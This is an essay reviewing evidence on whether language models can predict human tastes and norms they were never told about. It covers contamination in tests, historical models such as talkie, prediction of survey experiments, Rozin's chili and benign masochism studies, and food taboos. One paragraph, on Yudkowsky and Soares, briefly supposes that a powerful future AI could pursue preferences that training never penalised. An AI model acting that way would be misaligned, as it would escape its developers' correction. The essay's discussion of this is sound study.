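| The same people's other tastes, such as custard, fruit ices and iced drinks | Frozen sweetened cream | Flavours, and how popular it is |
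| What neighbouring peoples eat, including their ice cream | Ice cream | Local favourites, which may depend on early accidents |

The first three steps are predictions from origins. They get the aliens from bear fat to sweetened cream, which is further than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but they give little reason to freeze it. With some ingenuity, an alien who knew that cold makes food taste less sweet might think of freezing very sugary food to make it pleasant. Once the aliens know that the same people freeze fruit juice and enjoy cream in other desserts, ice cream is an obvious guess.

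Related preferences are useful for prediction because the same biology, farming and cooking helped shape them all. A predictor that has read enough complaints about lukewarm cola can infer, without a theory of why, that people dislike melted ice cream.

The discussion on LessWrong mentions akutaq, a whipped Arctic treat also known as Eskimo ice cream, and a sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts that one commenter's father-in-law enjoyed in the Alps. Someone who knew about these foods would have been less surprised that six bloggers liked the bear fat snack.

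But related preferences can mislead. People put salt on butter, chips and roast meat, so a predictor might reasonably conclude that they would sprinkle it on most ice cream too. The method also depends on what record is available. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that someone who watched early humans devour honeycomb might get an inkling that they had a sweet tooth, but that the consequences became obvious only once people could make more options for themselves. A record of what people ate before they had sugar mills and freezers would be far less useful for predicting ice cream than a record from afterwards.

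Language models have the later kind of record for people, so the aliens' failure would be poor evidence that models must fail too. Developers have no such record for a future AI, because nobody has yet seen what one would choose with vastly more power. But Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky, pointed out in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they do not want, whereas evolution could not select against a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed. Such penalties help only with behaviour that developers can produce and recognise during training, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about options that an AI would have only after it became powerful.

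## What counts as never having been told

A model that has read about custard, whipped cream and fruit ices might be able to infer ice cream, but it has almost certainly read about ice cream too, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had inferred anything. Researchers call this problem contamination, which means that the answer to a test question, or a close paraphrase of it, is in the model's training text. A published survey table or a single sentence in a travel blog can contaminate a test. Related facts, such as what neighbouring peoples eat, don't count as contamination, because researchers want to test whether a model can infer a preference from them.

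### Five grades of novelty

Tests differ in how far they go beyond what a model has read. Suppose that in a river village, a dead person's family eats no eel for a month after the funeral. This is a norm rather than a taste. Researchers could use the village to test a model in five ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What the model must predict | What could leak | What a correct prediction would show |
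|---|---|---|---|
| New person | Whether one more villager keeps the rule, after reading about the others | The rule itself, or the share of villagers who keep it | The model knows what is usual in the village |
| New question | Whether mourners also avoid catfish, after reading about eel | The same question in other words, or a general remark that mourners eat no fish | It can extend a known custom to a related case |
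| Society without survey data | Whether mourners avoid eel, when no survey has covered the village | A missionary's diary, an ethnography, a travel blog | It can work from neighbouring and related peoples, unless it read a description that the researchers missed |
| Period after the training cutoff | Whether mourners still avoid eel ten years after the training text ends | Documents with the wrong date, or a wrongly stated cutoff | It can foresee change, but only if the rule changed |
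| Invented preference | Whether mourners would avoid a new fish that breeders have just created | Nothing about this fish, but plenty about similar ones | It has some grasp of what the rule is about |

Predicting a new person's preferences is an easy test if nearly everyone behaves alike, because the model can give the most common answer. Predicting preferences in a later period can be just as easy, because most customs last longer than ten years.

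The invented fish is a fair test only if the researchers ask real mourners about it. If they instead invented the whole village and decided what its people avoid, a correct answer might only show that the model can guess what an author would make up.

The village without survey data most closely tests whether a model can infer what nobody told it, but it is also the easiest case to get wrong. The village's customs may still appear in the training text. A grandchild who moved to the city may have mentioned the eels in a forum post, and nobody can search all of a commercial model's training text to find out. A model can also guess the answer from the question, because people seldom ask whether mourners avoid a food unless there is something odd about it. The researchers would therefore have to ask about many ordinary foods as well.

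One correct answer is weak evidence, since a random guess between two options would be right half the time. Correct answers for ten unrelated villages would be much stronger evidence, because random guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. The researchers also have to write the rule down to score the prediction, and once they publish it, later models may be trained on it, which would invalidate the test for those models.

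### New people and new questions

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 social media posts. The researchers described each participant to 27 models in three levels of detail and had the models predict that person's reactions, including likes and dislikes. This comes closer to testing taste than most studies do, and the models had only modest success. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

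Models have done better at predicting average answers to new questions. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote two questionnaires, one from a psychiatric manual and one from an astrology textbook, and made its predictions before anyone had seen the questions. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that GPT-4 predicted both the average answers and which answers would go together. No text could have contained the results, but statements about finding it easy to trust others are common in older questionnaires, so the questions were new mainly in their wording. They also measured how people describe themselves, not what they enjoy. Rotem Monsa, who led the study, expected weaker results in other languages and cultures because the models learn mainly from English text.

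### Predicting 469 experimental effects

The largest test of this kind is a study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, which means they filed their plans in advance. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. A text's effect is the difference between the average answer of its readers and that of a comparison group. The 70 experiments measured 469 such effects.

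Ashokkumar and colleagues described imaginary Americans to GPT-4, gave it the texts and questions, and asked how each person would respond. They used the difference between the groups' average simulated answers as the predicted effect and compared it with the measured one. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff. If GPT-4 had been relying on memorised results, it should have done worse on those. The two sets contain different experiments, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unseen studies better than familiar ones.

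GPT-4 predicted the results about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts did. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, points out that combining the two forecasts worked better than either alone. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in these studies, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

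GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects, which it overestimated by about a factor of two. The high correlation does not reflect this error, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

### Why Americans reading texts are an easier case

This is strong evidence that a language model can predict results it has not read, but much weaker evidence that it can predict culturally contingent preferences, partly because an effect is a difference between two groups. Suppose 40 per cent of Americans support a policy and a message raises this to 44 per cent. A model that predicts 60 and 64 per cent gets the effect exactly right, although it is 20 points wrong about how many Americans support the policy. The error cancels out because both groups come from the same population. Errors may not cancel out in a comparison of how much people in Thailand and Japan like chili,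 because a model can be wrong about each country in a different way.

The experiments were also new to GPT-4 only in that it had not read their results. It had read an enormous amount by and about Americans, including other studies of how they respond to messages. In the village example, this would be like predicting the catfish rule after reading several books about the village. The participants also only read words and answered in words, which is close to what a language model does.

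Even with Americans, models' success depends on what researchers ask for. Bickley notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Extra training may correct some of these faults. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. This made their best model's predictions match the spread of human answers 36 per cent better in studies that were entirely new to it.

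Lehr (2024) got a more discouraging result with an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could simulate known findings but had little success with highly novel data. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about current ones. But it suggests that a model good at predicting familiar kinds of results may not be equally good at predicting unfamiliar ones.

### Checking whether a model remembers the answer

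Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, show how researchers can check for contamination when they cannot search the training text. They had four models predict people's estimates, in each of 125 countries, of how many others would give money to fight climate change. They asked the models to recall the survey's figures, compared versions of models trained before and after the survey came out, and tested whether models that had more opportunity to see the data did better. In a further experiment, they changed the figures in the prompt to see whether the predictions changed too. They found little sign that the models were retrieving memorised values. The survey measured beliefs about other people rather than tastes, but the same checks would work for tastes.

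The models had little other knowledge to use either. When the prompt contained only a country's name, the correlations between predicted and measured values ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, roughly what random guesses would get. The correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.67 when Powdthavee and Geiger added the share of people in each country who said they would give money themselves. Without that figure, facts about income, education, religion and temperature made almost no difference.

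The predictions looked better when judged by average error. With all the available information, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 5.06 percentage points on average, but guessing 41.31 per cent for every country, the average of the 125 measured values, was off by only 5.44 points. The four models were small or already fairly old, so a current one might do better. Still, the study found almost no memorisation and almost no inference from a country's name, which shows that predictions can be free of contamination and still be poor.

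None of these checks is conclusive. A model that cannot recite a table when asked might still make predictions that lean towards the table's figures. Comparing results before and after a training cutoff depends on knowing the cutoff, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the dates that developers state. That study tested forecasts of quantities such as Wikipedia traffic and found a slight advantage on a familiar kind of data, even when the figures were too recent for the model to have seen. Similarly, a model would already have seen most of the questions in a survey from next year.

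A more direct check is to compare an ordinary model with one whose training text cannot have contained the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) did this for economic forecasts based on central bank statements, using models whose training text ended at known dates. The ordinary models had memorized economic outcomes that came too late to appear in the date-limited models' training text. The differences between larger and smaller models were too uncertain to establish whether larger models memorize more.

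### Talkie, a model that stops in 1930

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove what it knows about later events. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford instead trained a model called talkie on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The model has 13 billion parameters, or weights. Its training text contains 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

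All of this text came from paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In the researchers' experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI-based transcription makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

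To turn the base model into a chatbot, the researchers trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this brought in modern influence. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. The base model would therefore be the safer choice for a test of tastes.

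Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature. Surprisal is higher for text the model rates as less probable. If a model assigns probability P to a description that is n bytes long, the surprisal is −log₂(P) / n bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ would score 1.2. Talkie's average surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and levelled off for later events.

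On its own, this could mean that descriptions of recent events are harder to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events, with a modern model for comparison. The modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries, while the surprise of models trained on old text was higher for events after their cutoffs. So the cutoffs clearly affect what information the models contain. But low surprise at an event doesn't show that a model could have forecast it, and neither test included tastes.

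### How the present leaks into old text

Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as free of contamination by construction, but they also report some contamination in talkie. The smaller version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The researchers built a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some.

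Luo and colleagues tried to prevent more of this leakage when they trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the scans. Such text can reappear in a model's output, and another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". When Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions, every answer had to come from an old document and could use only words in that document, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the". They say removing all leakage is still difficult.

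How much a leak matters depends on the test. Knowing that Germany was divided would hardly help a model predict whether Americans would come to enjoy raw fish, but one misdated cookbook could invalidate the test by revealing the answer.

### Could such a model predict later tastes?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a historical model can predict later tastes or norms. The closest experiment is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which talkie judged morally contested situations as good, bad or neither. However, it studied people living today. Its 240 participants tried to predict the judgments of either talkie or a modern model, and those who had talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The study did not compare the judgments with later opinion, and it warns that talking to such a model does not establish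 what people in the past believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent a given period, adds that the written record covers only a biased sample of what people did.

Researchers could still test talkie on later tastes. They could list foods whose popularity in English-speaking countries changed after 1930, along with foods whose popularity stayed the same and new foods that failed. They would describe each one in words that a reader in 1930 would understand, such as "slices of raw fish on rice with vinegar" for sushi. They could then compare the probabilities that talkie's base model gives to sentences in which people enjoy the dish and to those in which people find it revolting. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. The twin would show how well such a model does when its training data probably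 includes the answer.

The right baseline is to assume that nothing changes. If 30 of 40 tastes stayed the same, that rule gets 75 per cent right, so the same score from a model is no evidence that it can predict change. Researchers would need to check how many of the ten changes the model predicted, and how often it wrongly predicted change in the other 30.

A series of models with different cutoffs, such as Ranke-4B, would make contamination easier to detect. If a model trained on text up to 1913 predicts a taste badly and one trained on text up to 1946 predicts it well, researchers could search the text from the years between for mentions of that taste. The test need not be limited to English speakers, since there are also Polish models with cutoffs before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and a Classical Chinese model (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

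Most of the materials for testing this with opinions already exist. *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives models a country, a period and a survey question, and asks for the most common answer. One question asks whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The most common French answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. Modern models have read text from both periods, so they might repeat the change from that text instead of predicting it. But *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Researchers could ask the 2010 version to predict the French answer in 2020.

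### How many people is a model's knowledge worth?

Even when a prediction is free of contamination, it is hard to tell how much knowledge its score represents. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes measuring this by the equivalent sample size, which is the number of people an ordinary statistical model would have to learn from to predict as well as the language model.

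To calculate the equivalent sample size, they first measure the language model's average error, e(LLM), on a set of people. They then train a statistical model on N people from the same survey, test it on the others, and repeat this with different groups of N people to get an average error, e(N). The equivalent sample size is the smallest N for which e(N) is no greater than e(LLM). A value of 1 means the language model adds nothing useful. The result depends on the statistical model, so they recommend choosing one that suits the task.

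Researchers applied the measure to GPT-4 using a long-running survey of American households. They described each person by age, state, job, education, religion and other details, then asked GPT-4 to predict one further fact. They also used two statistical models, a penalised regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Fact to predict | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
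|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24 per cent wrong | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking | 40 per cent wrong | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared error) | 17 to 20 people |
| Smoking | 23 per cent wrong | 1 person |

The sample sizes are lower limits at 95 per cent confidence, and each range covers the two statistical models. GPT-4 was wrong slightly less often about smoking than about home ownership, yet its knowledge of smoking was worth nothing by this measure. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so a statistical model can do well by predicting that nobody does. Of the four, drinking and smoking are the closest to tastes, but they are behaviours and depend on much besides enjoyment.

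The researchers guarded against contamination by using survey data that came out in October 2024, well after GPT-4's stated cutoff of April 2023, and that people must register to download. But the survey has run since 1968 and economists have published a great deal about it, so the test covers new people from a very well-known group.

A model that had memorised the survey would get an enormous equivalent sample size, so researchers have to rule out memorisation before relying on the measure. They also have to choose the right unit. If everyone in the river village keeps the eel rule, one interview is enough to learn it, and no model's equivalent sample size could be much larger than one person. It would be more informative to count how many other villages a researcher would have to visit before an ordinary statistical model could predict the next village's rules as well as the language model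 does.

Powdthavee and Geiger's results allow a rough calculation of this kind for countries. A simple regression trained on about 90 countries had an average error of 3.90 points on the rest, compared with 4.48 for Claude 3.5 Haiku given the same information. By that comparison, Claude's knowledge was no more useful for prediction than data from about 90 countries, and possibly from far fewer, although the difference in error could be due to chance.

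## Enjoying what hurts: chili, fear and sad music

Much of what psychologists know about acquired tastes comes from a village near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, where Paul Rozin spent a month watching how people served and ate chili. In an NPR interview that WGBH republished, Rozin said that about 1,500 people lived in the village, that children began to like chili at four or five, and that everyone older loved it.

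The village's dogs and pigs also ate chili every day, because they lived on leftovers. Rozin offered a few of them a choice between a cheese cracker and a cracker with hot sauce, and none preferred the hot one. So eating chili regularly is not enough to make an animal like it.

Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, combined observations, interviews and measurements in Mexico and the United States. They concluded that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili seems to be enough to make people like it. In the Mexican village they studied, this happens without planning because children eat what the family eats. People who like chili enjoy the same burn that puts others off. Rozin calls this change from dislike to enjoyment a hedonic reversal.

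### Why a false alarm can be pleasant

Rozin's explanation is benign masochism. Capsaicin sets off an innate warning system, and the body defends itself with tears and sweat. But people know that the alarm is false, and they enjoy the feeling of mastery. They enjoy fear on a roller coaster in much the same way. Viewers can enjoy feeling sad during a film because they know that the story is not real.

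If this is right, people should still feel the unpleasant sensation after they come to like it. They should enjoy the body's defensive reactions, and their favourite intensity should often be close to the most they can bear. They should not enjoy sensations that could easily mean real harm. Rozin, Guillot and colleagues give the example of nausea in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (2013). Nobody seems to like nausea, and it is hard to dismiss as harmless. They have not heard of anyone enjoying boredom either. Boredom is safe, so safety alone is not enough to make an unpleasant experience enjoyable.

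### Twenty-nine unpleasant pleasures

Rozin and colleagues tested these ideas by asking 243 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate how much they liked 30 activities, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as I like anything"). They asked the same questions of 147 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They left tobacco out of the analysis because many participants were unfamiliar with it.

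They had sorted 26 of the other 29 activities into eight groups. They checked the groups with factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers rise and fall together as expected. The groups fitted the answers well.

| Group | Activities | Share of students scoring each activity above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Sad films, novels, music and paintings; crying at films | 49 to 61 per cent |
| Burning | Spicy food, tacos with hot sauce, mouth burn, watering eyes, sweating | 24 to 65 per cent |
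| Disgust | Disgusting jokes and experiences, squeezing pimples, picking one's nose | 33 to 53 per cent |
| Fear | Thrill rides, frightening films, a pounding heart | 42 to 74 per cent |
| Pain | Painful massage, flashes of hot or cold pain | 14 to 63 per cent |
| Alcohol | Beer, scotch | 33 to 51 per cent |
| Exhaustion | Physical activity, exhaustion after effort | 68 to 78 per cent |
| Bitterness | Bitter foods, unsweetened coffee | 23 to 31 per cent |

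The study measured preferences rather than norms or opinions, but its cutoff for enjoyment, a score above 50, is arbitrary. The scale also doesn't measure dislike, so someone who hates scotch and someone who is indifferent to it might both answer 0. The researchers chose activities they knew some people enjoy, so the results don't show how many unpleasant experiences people can come to like.

Someone who enjoys one kind of unpleasant experience is only somewhat more likely to enjoy another. Correlations between these kinds ranged from 0.11, for sadness and alcohol, to 0.47, for disgust and pain. Female students rated sad things 56 on average, compared with 40 for male students, while men rated beer and scotch higher than women did.

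The evidence that people like to go close to their limit is mixed. Rozin and Schiller had chili eaters taste hotter and hotter crackers, and many preferred the level just below the one they found unpleasant or refused to try. In 2013, Rozin and colleagues asked 66 of the online participants about their favourite level of seven experiences, letting them skip any they disliked. Of those who answered, 59 per cent agreed that their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could tolerate. The figure was 43 per cent for the burn of chili and 37 per cent for sad music.

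People who had rated the activity itself above 50 were more likely to agree. Among them, 82 per cent agreed for roller coasters, 67 per cent for chili and 56 per cent for sad music. For painful massage the difference was small, with 29 per cent of this group agreeing, compared with 24 per cent of everyone who answered. Perhaps people like painful massages despite the pain, mainly because they loosen stiff muscles.

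### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that regular chili eaters feel less burn, but that would explain why they stop minding it better than why they enjoy it. Uçuk and Spence describe an experiment with 82 adults in which frequent chili eaters rated capsaicin solutions as less intense than other people did, and liked them more. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, a review, cites another experiment in which tasting a spicy solution for two weeks weakened the burn. But Rozin and colleagues cite evidence that people can come to like chili without becoming less sensitive to it.

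The review also suggests that people come to like whatever is familiar, but chili was just as familiar to the village dogs, and they did not come to like it. Rozin and Schiller considered that people might come to like the burn by associating it with something pleasant, such as the improved taste of bland food, chili's effects after the meal, or approval from other people.

Experiments with animals make the social explanation more plausible. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) describes a study in which a caretaker offered two captive chimpanzees increasingly spicy crackers. The chimpanzees gradually came to prefer the spicy crackers to unseasoned ones, and the preference lasted for months. These two chimpanzees show that hedonic reversal is not unique to humans, though it seems rare in other animals.

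Galef's *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant* found that rats learn ordinary food preferences from one another. After eight half-hour meetings with a rat that had eaten one of two similarly tasty diets, the other rat preferred that diet for more than a month. Contact with the food alone did not have this effect.

Enjoyment of fear may need a different explanation from enjoyment of chili. In a survey by Clasen and colleagues, people who enjoyed horror more also expected more joy and surprise from it, which may make up for the fear, as PsyPost's *Study suggests the paradoxical enjoyment of horror media serves an evolutionary function* (2021) reports. Enduring something unpleasant can also show others how tough one is, according to Next Big Idea Club's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods*. Rozin and colleagues call benign masochism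 one of perhaps several mechanisms.

People may describe their tastes inaccurately, so it is useful to look at what they choose. In a later study, *Affective preferences in benign masochism*, Dyduch-Hazar and Mitschke (2023) let participants choose which kinds of video to watch. The options included a laughing woman, a forest, garbage and a vomiting man, according to Dolan (2024) in *The paradox of pleasure in pain*. Overall, the 285 students in the first experiment chose cheerful, exciting clips most often. Those who scored high on benign masochism chose intense, unpleasant clips more often than the others did, and felt better after watching them.

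Accounts conflict on whether the second experiment, with 262 students, replicated the findings. The study's abstract says it did, but Dolan reports that the researchers found no direct link between benign masochism and choosing unpleasant clips until they combined both experiments. The evidence that the questionnaire predicts choices is therefore modest.

### What people share and what their histories decide

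The ability to come to enjoy unpleasant sensations seems very widespread. Rozin and colleagues estimate that well over two billion adults on several continents enjoy the burn of chili. Biology may set some limits, as nausea suggests. But which sensations a population comes to enjoy depends heavily on what its members grow up with.

The history of chili is good evidence for this. The plant comes from the Americas, and nobody in India or West Africa had tasted it until Europeans brought it across the Atlantic. It is now one of the main flavours in both places. Someone in 1400 who knew everything about Indian bodies and Indian cooking might have predicted that Indians could learn to love a painful fruit, but not that such a fruit would become a main flavour in their food.

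Differences within one country can be just as large. *Spicy food consumption and risk of gastrointestinal-tract cancers* reports on 510,101 adults in ten areas of China. In a rural area of Hunan, 99.3 per cent ate spicy food at least six days a week, compared with 68.5 per cent in a rural area of Sichuan, a province famous for its spicy food. Across all ten areas, 30.1 per cent ate it that often and 32.7 per cent ate it rarely or never.

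*Association between frequency of spicy food consumption and hypertension* found that only 12.3 per cent of participants in Zhejiang, in eastern China, ate spicy food at least once a week. It cites a figure of 8.8 per cent for Haikou, which is in the tropics, so a hot climate would have been a poor predictor. These studies measured how often people eat spicy food. Some people in Hunan may eat it only because it is what they are served, but such large differences in consumption probably involve some difference in liking.

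There is less evidence about the other pleasures. All the participants in the 2013 study were Americans, and Rozin and colleagues expected both the list of activities and their popularity to vary by culture. In *Crying the pain away*, Spoor and Hormes (2022) gave the questionnaire to 585 people from diverse backgrounds and found the same eight groups of activities. Scores were related to acculturation, or how far a person has adopted the dominant culture. This suggests that culture affects how much people enjoy unpleasant things in general, as well as which ones they enjoy.

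### Why this is a hard case for a predictor

Predictors usually misjudge how strong a preference is, but one that assumes people avoid pain gets the direction wrong when they enjoy it. Suppose a diner tries the same curry at four bearable strengths and rates them, from mildest to hottest, 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A predictor that treats the burn as unpleasant might predict 8, 6, 4 and 2. Its predictions would have a correlation of −1 with the diner's ratings, and it would recommend the curry the diner likes least. Measuring the pain more accurately would make the predictor more confident without correcting the error.

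Seeing that the diner orders the hottest curry may not correct the mistake. The predictor could infer that the diner loves the flavour enough to tolerate the burn, and would prefer a curry with the same flavour and no burn. An assistant that acted on this would remove the burn the diner wanted.

It would also be wrong to assume that people enjoy every unpleasant but harmless experience. Only 14 per cent of the students rated flashes of cold pain above 50, and only 21 per cent rated smelly cheese that highly. A predictor therefore needs information about which unpleasant experiences a population has come to enjoy, which the principle of hedonic reversal does not provide.

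### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A language model might be even more likely to misjudge the diner if it expects people to behave more sensibly than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using choices between gambles. In one choice, a person can have 5 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options have an expected value of 5 dollars. Under a simple theory of rational choice, people always pick the option with the higher expected value.

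Liu and colleagues had models predict what people chose in 9,831 of these problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the expected value rule, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

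They also tested the reverse task, in which models saw what someone had chosen and judged how much that person wanted a certain item. With candies, GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to expect others to be rational. In another version the items were electric shocks, which the task assumed nobody wants. That assumption is reasonable for shocks but fails for chili.

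These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Later findings are less consistent, partly because most of the studies examine what models choose for themselves instead of what they predict people will choose. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people. In a game with four decks of cards, all five models learned to avoid the losing decks better than people did. In a betting game, people bet much more when the odds were good, while the models' bets changed less. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering follow the rules of rational choice more consistently than models that do not.

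But larger models are not more rational in every respect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Jin and colleagues tested models with many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences were more like people's.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) is the study closest to everyday tastes. The researchers had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam, with the purchase presented as either a treat or a routine errand. Every model chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, as people do. The theory being tested is that people buying a treat care less about price and more about quality. The researchers could check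 this in ten of the models, and they found both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt. A model can therefore make humanlike choices without weighing price and quality as people are thought to.

Two more recent sources make it likely that some models still overestimate how rational people are. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models played the participants in experiments on business decisions, such as forecasting demand. They reproduced the human biases but came closer to the best decision on average. Priyadarshini, in *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, describes a study that found the same tendency in strategic situations. The size of the error in the best current models is unclear.

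This is only indirect evidence about chili. In a gamble, everyone agrees that more money is better, and people pass up the option with the highest average payoff because they dislike risk or misjudge the odds. With chili, the model has to predict what each person considers better. Ordering the hottest curry is rational for someone who enjoys the burn. So a model could overestimate people's rationality and still predict their taste in curry, or predict their gambles well and get their taste in curry wrong.

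### Withholding one activity

Researchers could use Rozin's survey for a more direct test. They would tell a model what share of a population enjoys every activity but one, describe the missing activity, and ask what share enjoys it, repeating this for each activity. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but the survey is detailed enough to work out the baseline a model would have to beat.

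The natural baseline is the average of the other activities in the same group. To predict how many students enjoy sad music, for example, one would average the figures for sad films, novels and paintings and for crying at films. Using the students' scores above 50, the baseline gives results like these:

| Withheld activity | Average of the rest of its group | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Sad music | 55 per cent | 61 per cent |
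| Mouth burn from spicy food | 43 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Spicy food | 37 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Thrill rides | 46 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Frightening films | 62 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Painful massage | 22 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Flashes of cold pain | 46 per cent | 14 per cent |

Across the 26 grouped activities, the baseline is off by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other 25 activities, whatever their group, is off by 14.7 points, so knowing the group helps surprisingly little. A predictor that assumed nobody enjoys unpleasant things would be off by 46.6 points, so beating it would prove very little.

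A model that understood the activities should have an error well below 13.6 points. It might infer that a massage brings relief afterwards, while a blast of cold water brings nothing that a warm shower would not. Its error could not reach zero, because with 243 students, chance alone moves each share by two or three points. The researchers should also include experiences that almost nobody enjoys, such as nausea, to catch a model that has only learned to predict surprising answers.

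Contamination would be a serious problem. The survey results have been online for years, and any commercial model has been trained on many descriptions of roller coasters and massages. Researchers could use a historical model such as talkie and ask about pleasures that did not exist in 1930, such as horror video games. Or they could run a new survey about local pleasures that people have hardly written about.

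Testing a single population would still not show whether a model can predict cultural differences. Researchers would have to withhold an activity's popularity in one population and give the model its popularity in another. The baseline would then be much harder to beat. For example, one can predict an activity's share among the students by taking its share among the online participants and adding the average gap between the two samples on the other 25 activities. This gives an error of 6.6 points, about half that of the group average. But both samples were American. The same method would probably be far off if it were used to predict the popularity of spicy food in Zhejiang from its popularity in Hunan, and a model's knowledge of the two places could help there.

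## Taboos

A predictor that considers only what food does to the body will be wrong about chili, because people enjoy the burn, and about many safe, nourishing foods that people refuse. Many of these refusals are taboos, which are prohibitions that a group shares and whose breach brings disgust, shame, punishment or feared misfortune. The word comes from Polynesia, where James Cook's crews met people who were not allowed to feed themselves for a time after touching a corpse.

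In *Food Taboos in Archaeology*, Price (2026) describes waiting for a lizard to roast in the Jordanian desert while an American student listed the unusual animals he had eaten. A Jordanian colleague, who was about to eat the lizard, was disgusted that the list included dog.

According to Price, an archaeologist, a taboo is something a whole society avoids, mainly from emotion rather than reasoning. Price's own hatred of goat cheese is emotional but individual, so it is a personal disgust. A law is social, but people can obey it for practical reasons, such as staying out of prison. Etiquette is social too, but a guest who starts eating before the host seems rude, not unclean or in danger. These categories overlap, as with public nudity, which is often both illegal and taboo. A person can also follow a taboo without feeling it, like a visitor who gives up pork for a week to please a host.

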